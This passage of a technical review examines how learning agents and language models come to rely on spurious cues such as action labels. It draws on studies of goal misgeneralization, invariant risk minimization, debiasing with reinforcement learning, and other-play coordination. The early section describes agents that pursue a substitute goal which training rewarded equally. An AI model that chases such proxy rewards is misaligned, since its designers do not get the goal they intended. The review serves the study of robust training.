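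Randomizing 2% of levels produced a large improvement in CoinRun, but Langosco and colleagues did not test smaller nonzero shares, and 2% is not a general rule. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained agents in three simple maze games. In each, most training levels rewarded both the intended goal and a substitute, and between 0.001% and 10% of levels distinguished the two. The table shows their results alongside those from CoinRun.

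| Game | Substitute for the intended goal | Share of separating levels and result |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Go to the end of the level | 0%: agents generally ignored the coin; 2%: much better |
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | Agents needed about 10% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys instead of opening chests | Agents needed about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | 1% was enough |

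Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a theorem that explains why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and training stops at a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If separating levels make up a share of ε or less, at least one policy that always pursues the substitute meets this standard. The reward therefore doesn't rule out such a policy, though training may not find one.

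In the Prisoner's Dilemma, payoffs run from 0 to 4. If a share s of games has swapped labels, the rule "choose action2" loses s points on average, or s/4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best average on that scale could therefore settle on the label rule even if 8% of the games had swapped labels.

With two labels, an even split avoids the problem. Balance is harder when training includes many stories, formats and names, because a misleading combination may be rare. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest choosing training levels by *regret*, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the current policy's return. Levels in which the agent pursues the wrong goal have high regret, so they appear more often until the agent improves. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of levels were separating, while ordinary domain randomization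 failed at that share.

The method did less well with keys and chests. One version did worse than ordinary randomization. It estimated the best possible return from the agent's own past results, which were poor in the levels that mattered. Matrix games mostly avoid this problem because, when the opponent's strategy is known, a few lines of code can compute the best response and the exact regret of any choice. A designer could then repeat the framings in which the model loses the most points, but would still have to generate those framings, since replaying existing examples cannot reveal a problem that none of them contains.

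### Language-model agents in unfamiliar environments

Two studies from 2026 examine whether language-model agents transfer what they learn in one text environment to others. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested a light form of randomization at Meta. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by reinforcement learning in one environment at a time and tested it in the others. The environments were an online shop (WebShop), a household (ALFWorld), a science laboratory (SciWorld) and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

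Half of the training episodes added irrelevant text to the agent's observations, such as a household description mentioning that the wall was blue or that a monitor showed a shopping page. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same. The table shows average success rates in the three environments where the agent had *not* just trained. The starting model had already been trained on example episodes from all the environments except Sokoban.

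| Training environment | Before training | After ordinary training | After training with added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 23.5% | 16.8% | 17.9% |
| WebShop | 18.0% | 13.3% | 17.7% |
| Sokoban | 26.1% | 22.3% | 23.6% |

Ordinary training made the agent worse elsewhere. The added text reduced this decline but did not raise average performance above the starting level in any row. Two of the three improvements are only about one percentage point, which three runs per condition may not distinguish from chance. In experiments from an earlier version of the model, the added text raised scores in WebShop and ALFWorld but lowered them in Sokoban.

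Liu and colleagues recommend light randomization as a low-overhead way to preserve general abilities, and their results give this some support. But adding irrelevant text doesn't randomize a spurious cue. If action2 always means Defect, adding a sentence about a blue wall leaves the rule "choose action2" as profitable as before. The added text may teach a model to find the payoffs in a cluttered prompt, but only varying the labels removes the reward for relying on them.

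Reasoning before acting made a larger difference in some cases. After training in ALFWorld, the agent succeeded in 30.5% of WebShop tasks when it reasoned step by step in both training and testing, but in only 1% when it reasoned in neither. With the earlier version of the model, turning reasoning off slightly raised success in ALFWorld itself, from 73% to 77%, so results from the training environment alone would have favored turning it off. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents without reasoning learn shallow patterns that work only in their training environment. This supports the previous section's suggestion that letting Gemma2-2b reason in writing might have made it less dependent on labels.

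In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at changes of interface, meaning the form in which an agent receives information and the commands it can give. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five environments and tested them in all five, with eight attempts per task. Scores rose by an average of about 51 points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger in the training environment, but by only 3.3 and 3.4 in the other four.

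Transfer was better between environments that required similar skills. Training the 7B model to answer questions with a search engine raised its WebShop score by 18 points, apparently because it learned to write better search queries. Training it in BabyAI, a grid world, lowered its WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to rely on BabyAI's list of available actions, which appears at every step and which WebShop doesn't provide.

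This explanation resembles the label problem, since the list was always present in training and nothing penalized the model for relying on it. But the 3B model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training, so the list cannot fully explain the result. Xi and colleagues did not vary the interface within an environment. Hiding the list in a random half of BabyAI episodes would test their explanation.

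Adding a second environment did not reliably help either. A 7B model trained in TextCraft, a crafting game, scored 38.3 in WebShop, but 23.0 after further training in BabyAI. Variety helps only if it removes the model's unwanted dependence on features of its training environment, and a second environment can introduce a new dependence.

### Costs

Wide randomization makes learning harder. Akkaya and colleagues found that policies trained from scratch with fixed randomization ranges learned more slowly when the ranges were wider. They suspect that a hard task with very wide ranges could become impossible to learn, because the policy would almost never earn a reward. Their Rubik's cube policy needed about 13,000 years of simulated experience, even with ranges that grew gradually. Liu and colleagues found that their agent could not learn tasks that included too much irrelevant text.

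Starting with narrow ranges is therefore sensible for a robot, but it could cause problems with labels. A model trained first on a single labelling can learn to choose by label before training includes any exceptions, and later training then has to undo that habit. It would be safer to start with an easy game under *both* labellings and widen the range of stories and payoffs later.

Randomization can also make a policy too cautious. A robot that can't tell how slippery an object is may do best on average with a slow, firm grip, even though a lighter one would usually work. The Stag Hunt from the first section has a similar trade-off. Suppose 40% of partners always cooperate, the rest always defect, and nothing in the prompt distinguishes them. Cooperating earns 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 points on average, and defecting earns 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.6 = 1.4. The best policy is therefore to always defect, although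 a policy that could identify its partner would earn 3 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.6 = 1.8.

In a repeated game, one round is enough to identify these partners, so a model that uses the history can recover most of the loss. In a one-round game, the description may be the only clue to how partners will behave. If it does predict their behaviour, randomizing it independently of that behaviour discards useful information.

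Finally, the randomized ranges may not include the conditions the policy will face. When Akkaya and colleagues reran an older block-turning policy after changing the robot and the simulator, its average fell from 18.8 targets to 4.0. Some policies do cope with conditions outside their training. The best Rubik's cube policy could still make several moves with a rubber glove on the robot hand or some of its fingers tied together, though Akkaya and colleagues did not measure how much worse it performed.

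Robot designers can measure the real system and check that their ranges include it, but designers of text games have no such reference point, because people can describe the same game in endlessly many ways. The strength of a test on a held-out framing therefore depends on how far that framing is from the training framings. A new pair of letters is a weak test for a model that has trained on hundreds of other pairs. A new kind of story, or a game described in prose after training only on tables, would be a stronger test.

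## Invariant risk minimization: learning what stays predictive across settings

Framing randomization only removes cues that the designer can change. In games collected from textbooks, business cases and old experiments, certain words may usually accompany the higher-payoff action, and rewriting every story may be impractical. But if those words predict that action better in one source than in another, the difference is a sign that the cue is spurious. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes a training method of the same name (IRM) that uses such differences.

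"Invariant Risk Minimization" uses the example of a program that tells cows from camels. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90% in another. A program trained on all the photographs together can learn that green means cow, and then fail on a cow standing on a beach. The animal's shape is equally predictive in both countries. Mixing the two sets of photographs, as is usual in machine learning, discards the evidence that would distinguish shape from background.

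### One predictor for several environments

IRM treats each collection of training data as a separate *environment*, e. It divides the model into a representation Φ, which is what the model extracts from the input, and a classifier w, which turns that into a prediction. The risk Rᵉ is the average error, or loss, in environment e. Ordinary training, also called *empirical risk minimization*, looks for the lowest total risk. IRM adds a condition:

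minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to w ∈ argminᵥ Rᵉ(v∘Φ) for every training environment e.

The second line requires a single classifier to be the best one for Φ in each environment separately. For the usual loss functions, this means E[Y | Φ(X) = h], the expected answer given what the model has extracted, must be the same in every environment where h occurs. A green background fails this test because it predicts cows better in one country than in the other.

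The problem is *bi-level*: checking the condition for a single Φ requires solving another minimization in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1, in which Φ makes the whole prediction and w is just the number 1:

minimize Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · |∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)|² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

The gradient shows whether scaling all the predictions up or down would reduce the loss in environment e. If it would, the predictions are too cautious or too confident there, and the training objective adds a penalty with weight λ.

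A model that ignores its input can satisfy the invariance condition, just as a policy that chooses actions by coin flip is perfectly payoff-invariant. The condition alone therefore does not guarantee a useful model, and only the risk term pushes the model to predict well.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on a modified version of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The model had to classify each digit as low (0–4) or high (5–9). They reversed the correct answer for a random 25% of images, so a model that used only the digit's shape could be right at most 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the answer in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% in the test environment.

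| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

A model trained the ordinary way relied on colour and did far worse than guessing when the link between colour and label reversed. Training with IRMv1 lowered training accuracy somewhat but mostly avoided this failure. Removing the colour worked better still, which is encouraging for a designer who knows which cue to remove.

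### The same problem with labels

The example translates directly into games, with action labels in place of colour and payoff comparisons in place of shape. Suppose the model must say, in each training game, which of two actions pays more against a known opponent. The prompt calls one *action1* and the other *action2*, and lists them in random order. Each set of framings is an environment, and action2 pays more in 90% of games in one environment and 80% in the other. The model can also compare the payoffs, but it misreads a quarter of the payoff tables, whatever the labels are.

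| | 90% environment | 80% environment |
|---|---|---|
| The payoff comparison is right | 75% | 75% |
| The label is right | 90% | 80% |
| When both favour the same action, it pays more | 96% | 92% |
| When they disagree, the label is right | 75% | 57% |

With equal numbers of games from the two environments, always choosing action2 is right 85% of the time, and following the payoff comparison is right 75% of the time. When the two disagree, the action2 label is right 65% of the time, so a model that maximizes reward should follow the label every time. If it is later given games where action2 pays more only 10% of the time, it will be wrong in 90% of them.

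IRM would reject this policy. The payoff comparison is equally reliable in both environments, but the last row of the table shows that the label's meaning changes. IRMv1 detects the change through the gradient. With half the squared error as the loss, the best predictor for the combined data makes predictions that are too cautious in the 90% environment, where the gradient is −0.042, and too confident in the 80% environment, where it is +0.042. For a predictor that uses only the payoffs, the gradient is zero in both. But because these gradients are small and ignoring the label raises the loss considerably, the payoff-only predictor scores better than the ordinary one only when λ exceeds about 87. The result therefore depends heavily on the designer's choice of λ.

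Random relabelling avoids this choice. Following the label then succeeds only 50% of the time, as it does when labels are split evenly in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while comparing payoffs succeeds 75% of the time. Ordinary reward maximization therefore favours reading the payoffs, even without a penalty.

Randomizing the labels in only a share ρ of the games also helps, because it lowers the label's average reliability from 85% to (85 − 35ρ)%. The label becomes less reliable than the payoff comparison once ρ exceeds about 29%. For a weaker model that reads only 60% of tables correctly, ρ would have to exceed about 71%.

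The games differ from Colored MNIST because a model can learn to read payoff tables better, whereas the random errors in Colored MNIST are permanent. A model that reads the tables perfectly gains nothing from the game's label. Arjovsky and colleagues note more generally that ordinary training can find an invariant predictor when one with zero error exists, though it may need data from many environments.

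Learning to compare payoffs is difficult because a model that still reads them poorly earns more reward by following the label, which weakens the training pressure to read them better. Lopez-Paz (2026), one of IRM's inventors, suggests in *Against All Likelihood* that models quickly learn a simple pattern that fits most training examples and memorize the exceptions. With a fixed set of games, a model could learn "choose action2", memorize the 15% of games where this fails, and score perfectly in training without learning to compare payoffs. Drawing new games throughout training would prevent this.

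### When framings can vary only in part

A designer who can relabel every game has little need for IRM. Arjovsky and colleagues present their method as a way to discover *unknown* invariances, and contrast it with techniques such as data augmentation, which enforce known ones by adding altered copies of the training examples. The designer already knows that relabelling should not change a player's choice, and can easily make relabelled copies of a matrix game.

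IRM is more promising for the collected games at the start of this section. A word like "partner" may appear with the higher-payoff action in most business cases but less often in textbook exercises. Rewriting the stories could accidentally change the game, and the designer may not have noticed the word. IRM requires only a record of which collection each game came from.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) explains that IRM also assumes spurious correlations vary across the training environments, here the collections of games, while the relevant ones stay the same. If "partner" marked the better action in 90% of games in every collection, IRM would have no basis for rejecting it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, also warns that a spurious feature can look invariant when the environments do not vary the right factors.

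Splitting one collection at random would not help, because both halves would contain the same correlations. Splitting it by an arbitrary feature could make matters worse. For example, if a designer sorted games by which action won, the payoff comparison would look unstable, because when it favoured action2 it would be right more often in one group than in the other.

### How many environments are enough

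The label example has one spurious cue and two environments, but real descriptions contain many cues. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analysed a setting where the average values of a set of spurious features differ between environments. When the input is a linear mixture of all the features and the predictor is also linear, IRM generally recovers the best invariant predictor only if there are more environments than spurious features, so twenty independent cues would require at least 21 environments.

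With fewer environments, a model can combine cues so that their differences across environments cancel. Suppose the label is more informative in textbook games and the order of the actions is more informative in business cases. A suitable mixture of the two could have the same optimal classifier in both collections and so pass IRM's test, although neither cue would pass alone. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that such a predictor can have a lower training error than the best invariant one, even if it uses only spurious features.

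More complicated models can fail in another way. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features on inputs typical of the training environments, but uses all the features on other inputs. It incurs almost no penalty in training, yet it behaves like an ordinarily trained model in a sufficiently different environment. Its accuracy can be close to zero if the spurious correlations are reversed there.

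This proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training will find it. Still, it shows that a small IRM penalty is no substitute for testing a game-playing model on a held-out framing. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that IRM can succeed if the training environments cover the range of possible ones, but that ordinary training should then do just as well. Framing randomization is meant to provide this coverage.

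### What the practical penalty can miss

IRMv1 has a further weakness that appears even with a single spurious cue. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced Colored MNIST to two clues with fixed error rates, the same structure as the label example. With the original error rates, a strict version of the IRMv1 condition picks the invariant predictor. They then changed the rates so that, in game terms, the payoff comparison is right 90% of the time, and the label is right 80% of the time in one environment and 75% in the other.

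The table compares the resulting predictors. The middle column gives each one's confidence in the payoff comparison when the label contradicts it, and the last column gives its loss when the label is right only 10% of the time.

| Method | Confidence in the payoff comparison | Loss with a misleading label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72% | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 90% | 0.18 |
| Strict IRMv1 condition | 65% | 0.38 |

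The strict IRMv1 condition makes the predictor more dependent on the label than ordinary training does. All three predictors still favour the action that the payoff comparison favours, so a player who always takes the more likely action would make the same choices with all three. But a language model often samples its answer, and if it did so with these probabilities, it would follow the label in 35% of cases where the label and the payoff comparison conflict under the strict IRMv1 condition, and in 28% after ordinary training.

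IRMv1 fails here because it checks only one number per environment. This predictor is too confident when the clues agree and not confident enough when they disagree, and the two errors cancel in the gradient. Adding environments solves the problem only if the label's average reliability across them is between about 29% and 71%, which means the label must already be fairly uninformative.

When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on coloured digits with these error rates, IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training. They also found the strict condition very sensitive to sampling error. In another example, changing the error rates by at most half a percentage point replaced the invariant predictor with one that ignores its input, which in a game amounts to flipping a coin. A moderate λ can reduce this problem, but there is no established way to choose it.

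*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) attributes the failure to restricting w to linear functions and proposes a different invariance principle. The full IRM condition does not have this flaw, but it is much harder to optimize.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), two of IRM's inventors, compared it with ordinary training and seven other methods in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They trained 45,900 networks on seven image datasets and tested each method on environments it had not seen. When they used data from the training environments to choose settings such as λ, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy and IRM 66.0%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, whichever way they chose the settings.

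On Colored MNIST, the choice of settings determined the outcome. The figures below are averages of the results from holding out each of the three environments in turn.

| Data used to choose settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| The training environments combined | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| The test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

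IRM had a clear advantage only when the researchers could consult the test environment. Kamath and colleagues point out that the original Colored MNIST experiment also used test results to choose IRM's settings. Similarly, a designer who tunes λ on a held-out game framing would need another framing for the final evaluation, because the first would no longer be an independent test.

In IRM's defence, most of these datasets were not designed around a strong spurious cue. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that, outside Colored MNIST, a change of environment mainly affects how the images look and probably gives little information about the right answer. The comparison is therefore better evidence about photographs and drawings than about a label that marks the winning action in 90% of games. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also describe data augmentation as removing features, which works if the designer happens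 to remove the spurious ones.

Results with language have not been much better. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reviews a 2021 study by Dranker and colleagues in which IRM improved little on ordinary training at judging whether one sentence follows from another. The benefit depended on the amount of data and on how common and strong the spurious cue was.

Researchers have since proposed several methods to repair or replace the penalty. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* describes one that also limits how much information the representation keeps. This limit is relevant to games because it addresses cases where the invariant features fully determine the answer, as payoffs do when the opponent's strategy is known. A model that reads the payoffs perfectly can keep the label in its representation without violating IRM's condition, because the label adds nothing to the prediction. Limiting the information pushes the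 model to drop the label.

*Risk extrapolation*, which *From Approximation to Emergence* also covers, penalizes differences in risk between environments. In the 90%/80% example, the label rule "choose action2" has error rates of 10% and 20%, while the payoff comparison has an error rate of 25% in both environments. The variance of the label rule's error rates is only 0.0025, so the penalty needs a weight above 40 to outweigh the rule's lower average error. Risk extrapolation could also penalize a good policy if one environment has harder payoff tables than the other.

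*Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (2026) brings the idea closer to isomorphic games. It creates environments for training language models from sets of problems with the same logical structure, because ordinary reasoning data is not sorted into such sets. A designer of matrix games can generate these sets automatically, but can also balance the labels directly, so a more elaborate method would need evidence that it improves on simple balancing.

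### Balancing a cue in reinforcement learning

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a balanced cue in *Making Bias Non-Predictive* and included IRM in the comparison. They gave small language models two-choice exam questions with an added claim about popular opinion, such as that 90% of people preferred one option. The claim supported the right answer in half of the questions and the wrong one in the other half, so, like a randomized label, it carried no information about which answer would earn the reward.

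The training set had 4,637 questions in mathematics, physics, law and chemistry, and the test used 432 questions in four other subjects. For each question, the model wrote eight answers, and the algorithm reinforced those that scored above the group's average. A correct answer earned 1 point, with 0.1 more for showing the reasoning in the required format. If the claim was wrong, the model gained an extra 0.5 for resisting it and lost 0.5 for following it. If the claim was right, the model got no bonus for agreeing with it and lost 0.3 for a wrong answer.

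The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters. Stability is the share of questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without the added text.

| Test condition | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Stability before | Stability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added claim | 77.0% | 84.4% | – | – |
| Wrong claim about popular opinion | 70.1% | 83.3% | 63.6% | 80.0% |
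| Wrong claim from an authority | 73.1% | 75.6% | 68.5% | 72.9% |
| Correct answer moved to second place | 47.7% | 40.9% | 38.6% | 36.4% |

The model became much more resistant to the kind of claim it had trained on, and slightly more resistant to appeals to authority, which it had not seen in training. It remained strongly biased towards the first option, which is another reason to randomize the order of actions separately from their labels.

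Wang and colleagues also report a 39-point gain in both accuracy and stability when the prompt contained irrelevant personal details. This figure may be unreliable, because the untrained model's four scores in this condition are almost identical on the validation and test questions, which cover different subjects. One set of scores may have been copied by mistake.

Training needed a balance of right and wrong claims. When Wang and colleagues trained only on wrong claims, the model learned to oppose popular opinion. Its stability against wrong claims rose to 84.2%, but its stability when the claim was right fell from 90.4% to 71.2%.

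But balance was not enough in practice. A model trained with a reward for accuracy alone performed about the same as the untrained one, even though in theory that reward favours ignoring the claim, because following it gives the right answer only half the time. Training lasted just 200 steps, so a longer run might have had more effect. Still, the result suggests that 50% relabelling may not quickly remove an association learned in pretraining.

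The additional rewards create a bias toward opposing the claim. Ignoring the claim entirely is not the best policy for a model that is unsure of the answer, although Wang and colleagues argue that it is the best policy under their reward. Excluding format points, a model with no idea which option is right earns an average of 0.25 points by following the claim and 0.60 by opposing it. A model should follow the claim only if it is more than about 61% confident that the claim is right. Raising the penalty for wrongly opposing a correct claim from 0.3 to 1 would remove this asymmetry.

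The trained model still leaned towards the majority rather than becoming contrarian. It was right 91.9% of the time when the claim about popular opinion was correct and 83.3% when the claim was wrong. In a separate experiment, correct statements from authorities raised its accuracy by 12.7 points, compared with 7.3 before training. Wang and colleagues welcome this as a sign that the model still accepts legitimate expertise, but by their own definition of independence, adding such a statement should not change the answer.

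In the comparison with IRM, the two environments were questions with and without added claims. Against wrong claims about popular opinion, IRM reached 76.2% stability and the balanced method reached 80.0%. IRM did slightly better against authority claims, at 74.7% to 72.9%. With only 432 test questions, these differences are too small to establish which method is better. The environments also differed in whether a claim was present, whereas IRM is designed for cues whose reliability varies. A more direct test would use claims that are right 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, and compare IRM with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions.

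## Random relabelling in coordination games

In a *coordination game*, players do well only if their choices fit together, and they may not be able to work out from the payoffs which combination to choose. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are equally safe if both keep left or both keep right. A label that would be a spurious cue in the Prisoner's Dilemma can help here, because both players can use it to make the same choice. Whether the two players see the same labels, which hasn't mattered so far, now determines whether random relabelling removes the dependence on labels.

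### Self-play and other-play

Developers often train game-playing agents by *self-play*, in which one agent learns by controlling all the players. Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker, but in cooperative games it tends to produce private conventions. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of robots that learn to avoid collisions by swerving. Each training run settles on left or right at random, so robots from different runs crash half the time.

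*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with a lever game. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. They earn 1 point if they both pull the same one of nine levers, 0.9 if they both pull the tenth, and nothing if they pull different levers. A self-play agent learns to pull one of the nine and earns 1 point in training. When it is paired with an agent from another training run, the two match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. If both had learned to pull the 0.9 lever, they would match every time.

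The method that Hu and colleagues call *other-play* finds this solution. Let J(π₁, π₂) be the expected reward when the players use policies π₁ and π₂. Let Φ be the set of the game's *symmetries*, the relabellings that leave the game as it was. Shuffling the nine equal levers is a symmetry, but exchanging one of them with the 0.9 lever is not. The two training objectives are

self-play: maximize J(π₁, π₂);

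other-play: maximize E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))], with φ drawn uniformly from Φ.

Here φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after relabelling. If π₂ pulls lever 3 and φ sends lever 3 to lever 7, then φ(π₂) pulls lever 7.

Suppose both players pull the 0.9 lever with probability p and otherwise pull one of the nine. The relabelling spreads the partner's remaining pulls evenly over the nine levers, so the average reward is

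0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9.

This is 0.9 at p = 1, 0.11 at p = 0, and below 0.9 in between. In 30 training runs, the other-play agents learned to pull the 0.9 lever, both with their training partners and with agents they had not trained with.

Pulling the tenth lever works only if the stranger pulls it too. Treutlein and colleagues note that an agent trained to do well with a population of self-play agents would pull one of the nine equal levers at random, because none of those partners ever pulls the tenth. Other-play prepares an agent for partners that have solved the same problem in the same way.

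Other-play requires little change to existing training methods. At the start of each episode, every agent receives its own random symmetry of the game, which relabels both its observations and its actions. Hu and colleagues describe this as a special kind of domain randomization in which the agents act in *different* versions of the same environment.

### Other-play in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Players use a limited number of hints to tell each other about colours and numbers, and try to play five colours of cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Agents can develop private conventions for what hints mean. In one pair of self-play agents, the first used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but the second took it to mean "play your second card".

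Swapping the colours leaves Hanabi unchanged, so the researchers used permutations of the colours as symmetries. They added other-play to a strong self-play method called SAD, with and without an extra training task in which the agent predicted whether each card was playable. For each combination they trained 12 agents, using four network designs with three random seeds each.

| Training | Score with training partner | Score with other agents trained the same way |
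|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD + other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD + extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD + extra task + other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with training partners are nearly identical and do not reveal the differences in the last column. Other-play helped a lot, though the extra task alone helped slightly more. Hu and colleagues suggest that the task helps because it pushes agents to act on what they actually know about the cards.

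Other-play worked best with the simplest networks, whose agents cooperated almost perfectly with each other. Agents with larger networks found more varied strategies and cooperated less well, which is a reason for caution in applying the method to language models. Relabelling did not affect some of these strategies. For example, one agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that stays the same when the colours are permuted.

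The researchers also asked 20 people from a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a previously released self-play agent. Teams with the other-play agent averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games. Teams with the self-play agent averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85%. The other-play teams scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. The gap is large, but the agents also differed in other details of their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of other-play.

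Hu and colleagues also varied the training partners in other ways, with less success. They trained a population of agents, and separately had agents reason about each other's reasoning to a limited depth. None of these methods did well with unfamiliar partners in Hanabi, and all would fail in the lever game.

### Shared and separate relabelling

Training two copies of a language model on randomly labelled games does not necessarily implement other-play. The simplest program draws one framing per game and puts it in both players' prompts, which can make the players more dependent on labels.

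In a coordination game with two actions, A and B, each player earns 1 point if both choose the same action and 0 otherwise. For each game, the designer randomly labels one action J and the other F, and both players see the same labels. Two copies of a model that always choose J then earn full reward in every game. The random labelling prevents the models from favouring A over B, but they can still use the labels to coordinate perfectly.

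Reward pushes the models towards a label-based convention. If both copies choose J with probability x, they match with probability x² + (1 − x)². The payoff-invariant policy, x = ½, gives the lowest probability of matching, 0.5. At x = 0.6 the probability is 0.52, and it keeps rising as the preference for J gets stronger. A slight preference left over from pretraining is therefore likely to grow. Labels similarly influenced which equilibrium the players reached in Garcia Segura and colleagues' version of Chicken.

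The convention a model learns in one framing doesn't constrain the convention it learns in another. The model could choose J when the labels are J and F, the first option when the labels are shapes, and the second option when the story is about firms. With ten framings, all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to pick one action in each earn full reward. Adding framings increases the number of full-reward policies without making any of them invariant. Two models that picked their conventions independently would agree in about half of the framings and earn an average reward of 0.5.

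Now suppose the designer draws the labels separately for each player, so that one player's J is the other's F half of the time. If the players choose J with probabilities x and y, they match with probability

½[xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)] + ½[x(1 − y) + (1 − x)y] = ½.

Labels no longer help, but relying on them doesn't reduce reward, because no policy earns more than 0.5 in this game. Relying on them does reduce reward once the payoffs give the players a better way to coordinate. Suppose that matching on A gives a reward of 1 and matching on B gives 0.6. The table shows each player's average reward.

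| What the players do | Same labels | Separate labels |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose J | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| One chooses A, the other chooses J | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both choose A | 1 | 1 |

With the same labels, a player whose partner always chooses J loses 0.3 points by switching to A. The convention of choosing J is therefore an equilibrium, although both players would do better if they both read the payoffs. With separate labels, either player gains 0.1 points by making the same switch alone, and the partner then gains another 0.5 by following.

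Using one model for both players doesn't remove the trap. Suppose the two copies each start to choose A with probability e in games where J means B. If both see the same labels, their average reward in those games is 0.6(1 − e)² + e². This falls as e first rises from 0, and exceeds the original 0.6 only when e is above 0.75. Training that improves the policy in small steps could therefore easily leave it choosing J.

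The same argument applies to listing order, story and anything else that both prompts might share. Each player's prompt needs its own random draw of these features, and the program has to translate the partner's earlier moves into that player's labels. Each player's labels should stay fixed within an episode so that the players can build on earlier rounds.

Relabelling the actions does not rule out conventions based on player numbers. In Chicken, "player 1 goes straight and player 2 swerves" works whatever the actions are called. The original version of other-play does not cover such cases, but Treutlein and colleagues' generalization also permutes the players.

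Separate relabelling matters less in other settings. A programmed opponent that doesn't read the labels can't coordinate on them. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is dominant, so a shared label offers a selfish player no advantage. But a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can have many equilibria, and two learning models could use a shared story to choose among them.

### When several policies are equally good

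Hu and colleagues argued that other-play was the best algorithm for designers who cannot agree on labels. Treutlein and colleagues made the setting precise and found that this isn't always true. Their *label-free coordination problem* has three steps:

1. Each designer receives the same game under different random labels.
2. Each designer trains a full team with an agreed algorithm and keeps one member.
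3. The members they kept play one game together.

The problem is to find the algorithm that gives the highest expected reward in step 3.

Other-play falls short in a simple game with two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players earn 1 point if they pull the same lever and −1 if they don't. Between rounds, each sees which lever the other pulled. Without shared labels, they can only pull at random in the first round, for an average of 0. If they happen to match, they can use that fact in the second round, either by both repeating their choice or by both switching to the other lever. If they don't match, they pull at random again. Each plan is worth

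0 + ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5,

and Treutlein and colleagues prove that both are optimal under other-play. But when an agent that repeats meets an agent that switches, every success in the first round leads to a failure in the second, and the average reward is −0.5. If training produces the two plans equally often, two strangers earn 0 on average, no more than if they had pulled at random throughout.

In experiments by Treutlein and colleagues, other-play learned both plans about equally often. They suggest that a similar conflict, rather than imperfect training, may explain why SAD with other-play scores over 8 points lower in Hanabi with unfamiliar partners than with familiar ones.

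Their remedy is *other-play with tie-breaking*. Each designer trains several candidate policies and scores them with a function that all designers share, a neural network with fixed random weights that turns the record of a game into a number. Before scoring, the program replaces each label in the record with a number for its order of appearance, so pulling lever 1 twice and pulling lever 2 twice both become "0, 0". Each designer keeps the candidate with the highest average score. If the function ranks "repeat" above "switch", every designer who has trained at least one policy of each kind will choose "repeat".

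A designer with more candidates is more likely to have a "repeat" policy. If the plans are equally common, a designer with two candidates lacks one a quarter of the time, but a designer with 32 almost never does. Treutlein and colleagues tested the method with 32 candidates in two games, and it came close to the theoretical optimum in both. They also prove that the method solves the label-free problem.

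Treutlein and colleagues nevertheless consider the solution unsatisfactory, because it requires designers to agree on a random scoring function, which is the kind of arbitrary convention the problem was supposed to rule out. They would prefer a rule that people could arrive at independently, such as repeating what worked. They propose that designers should share only general ideas, without any code, parameters or random seeds, but acknowledge that general ideas are hard to distinguish from implementation details.

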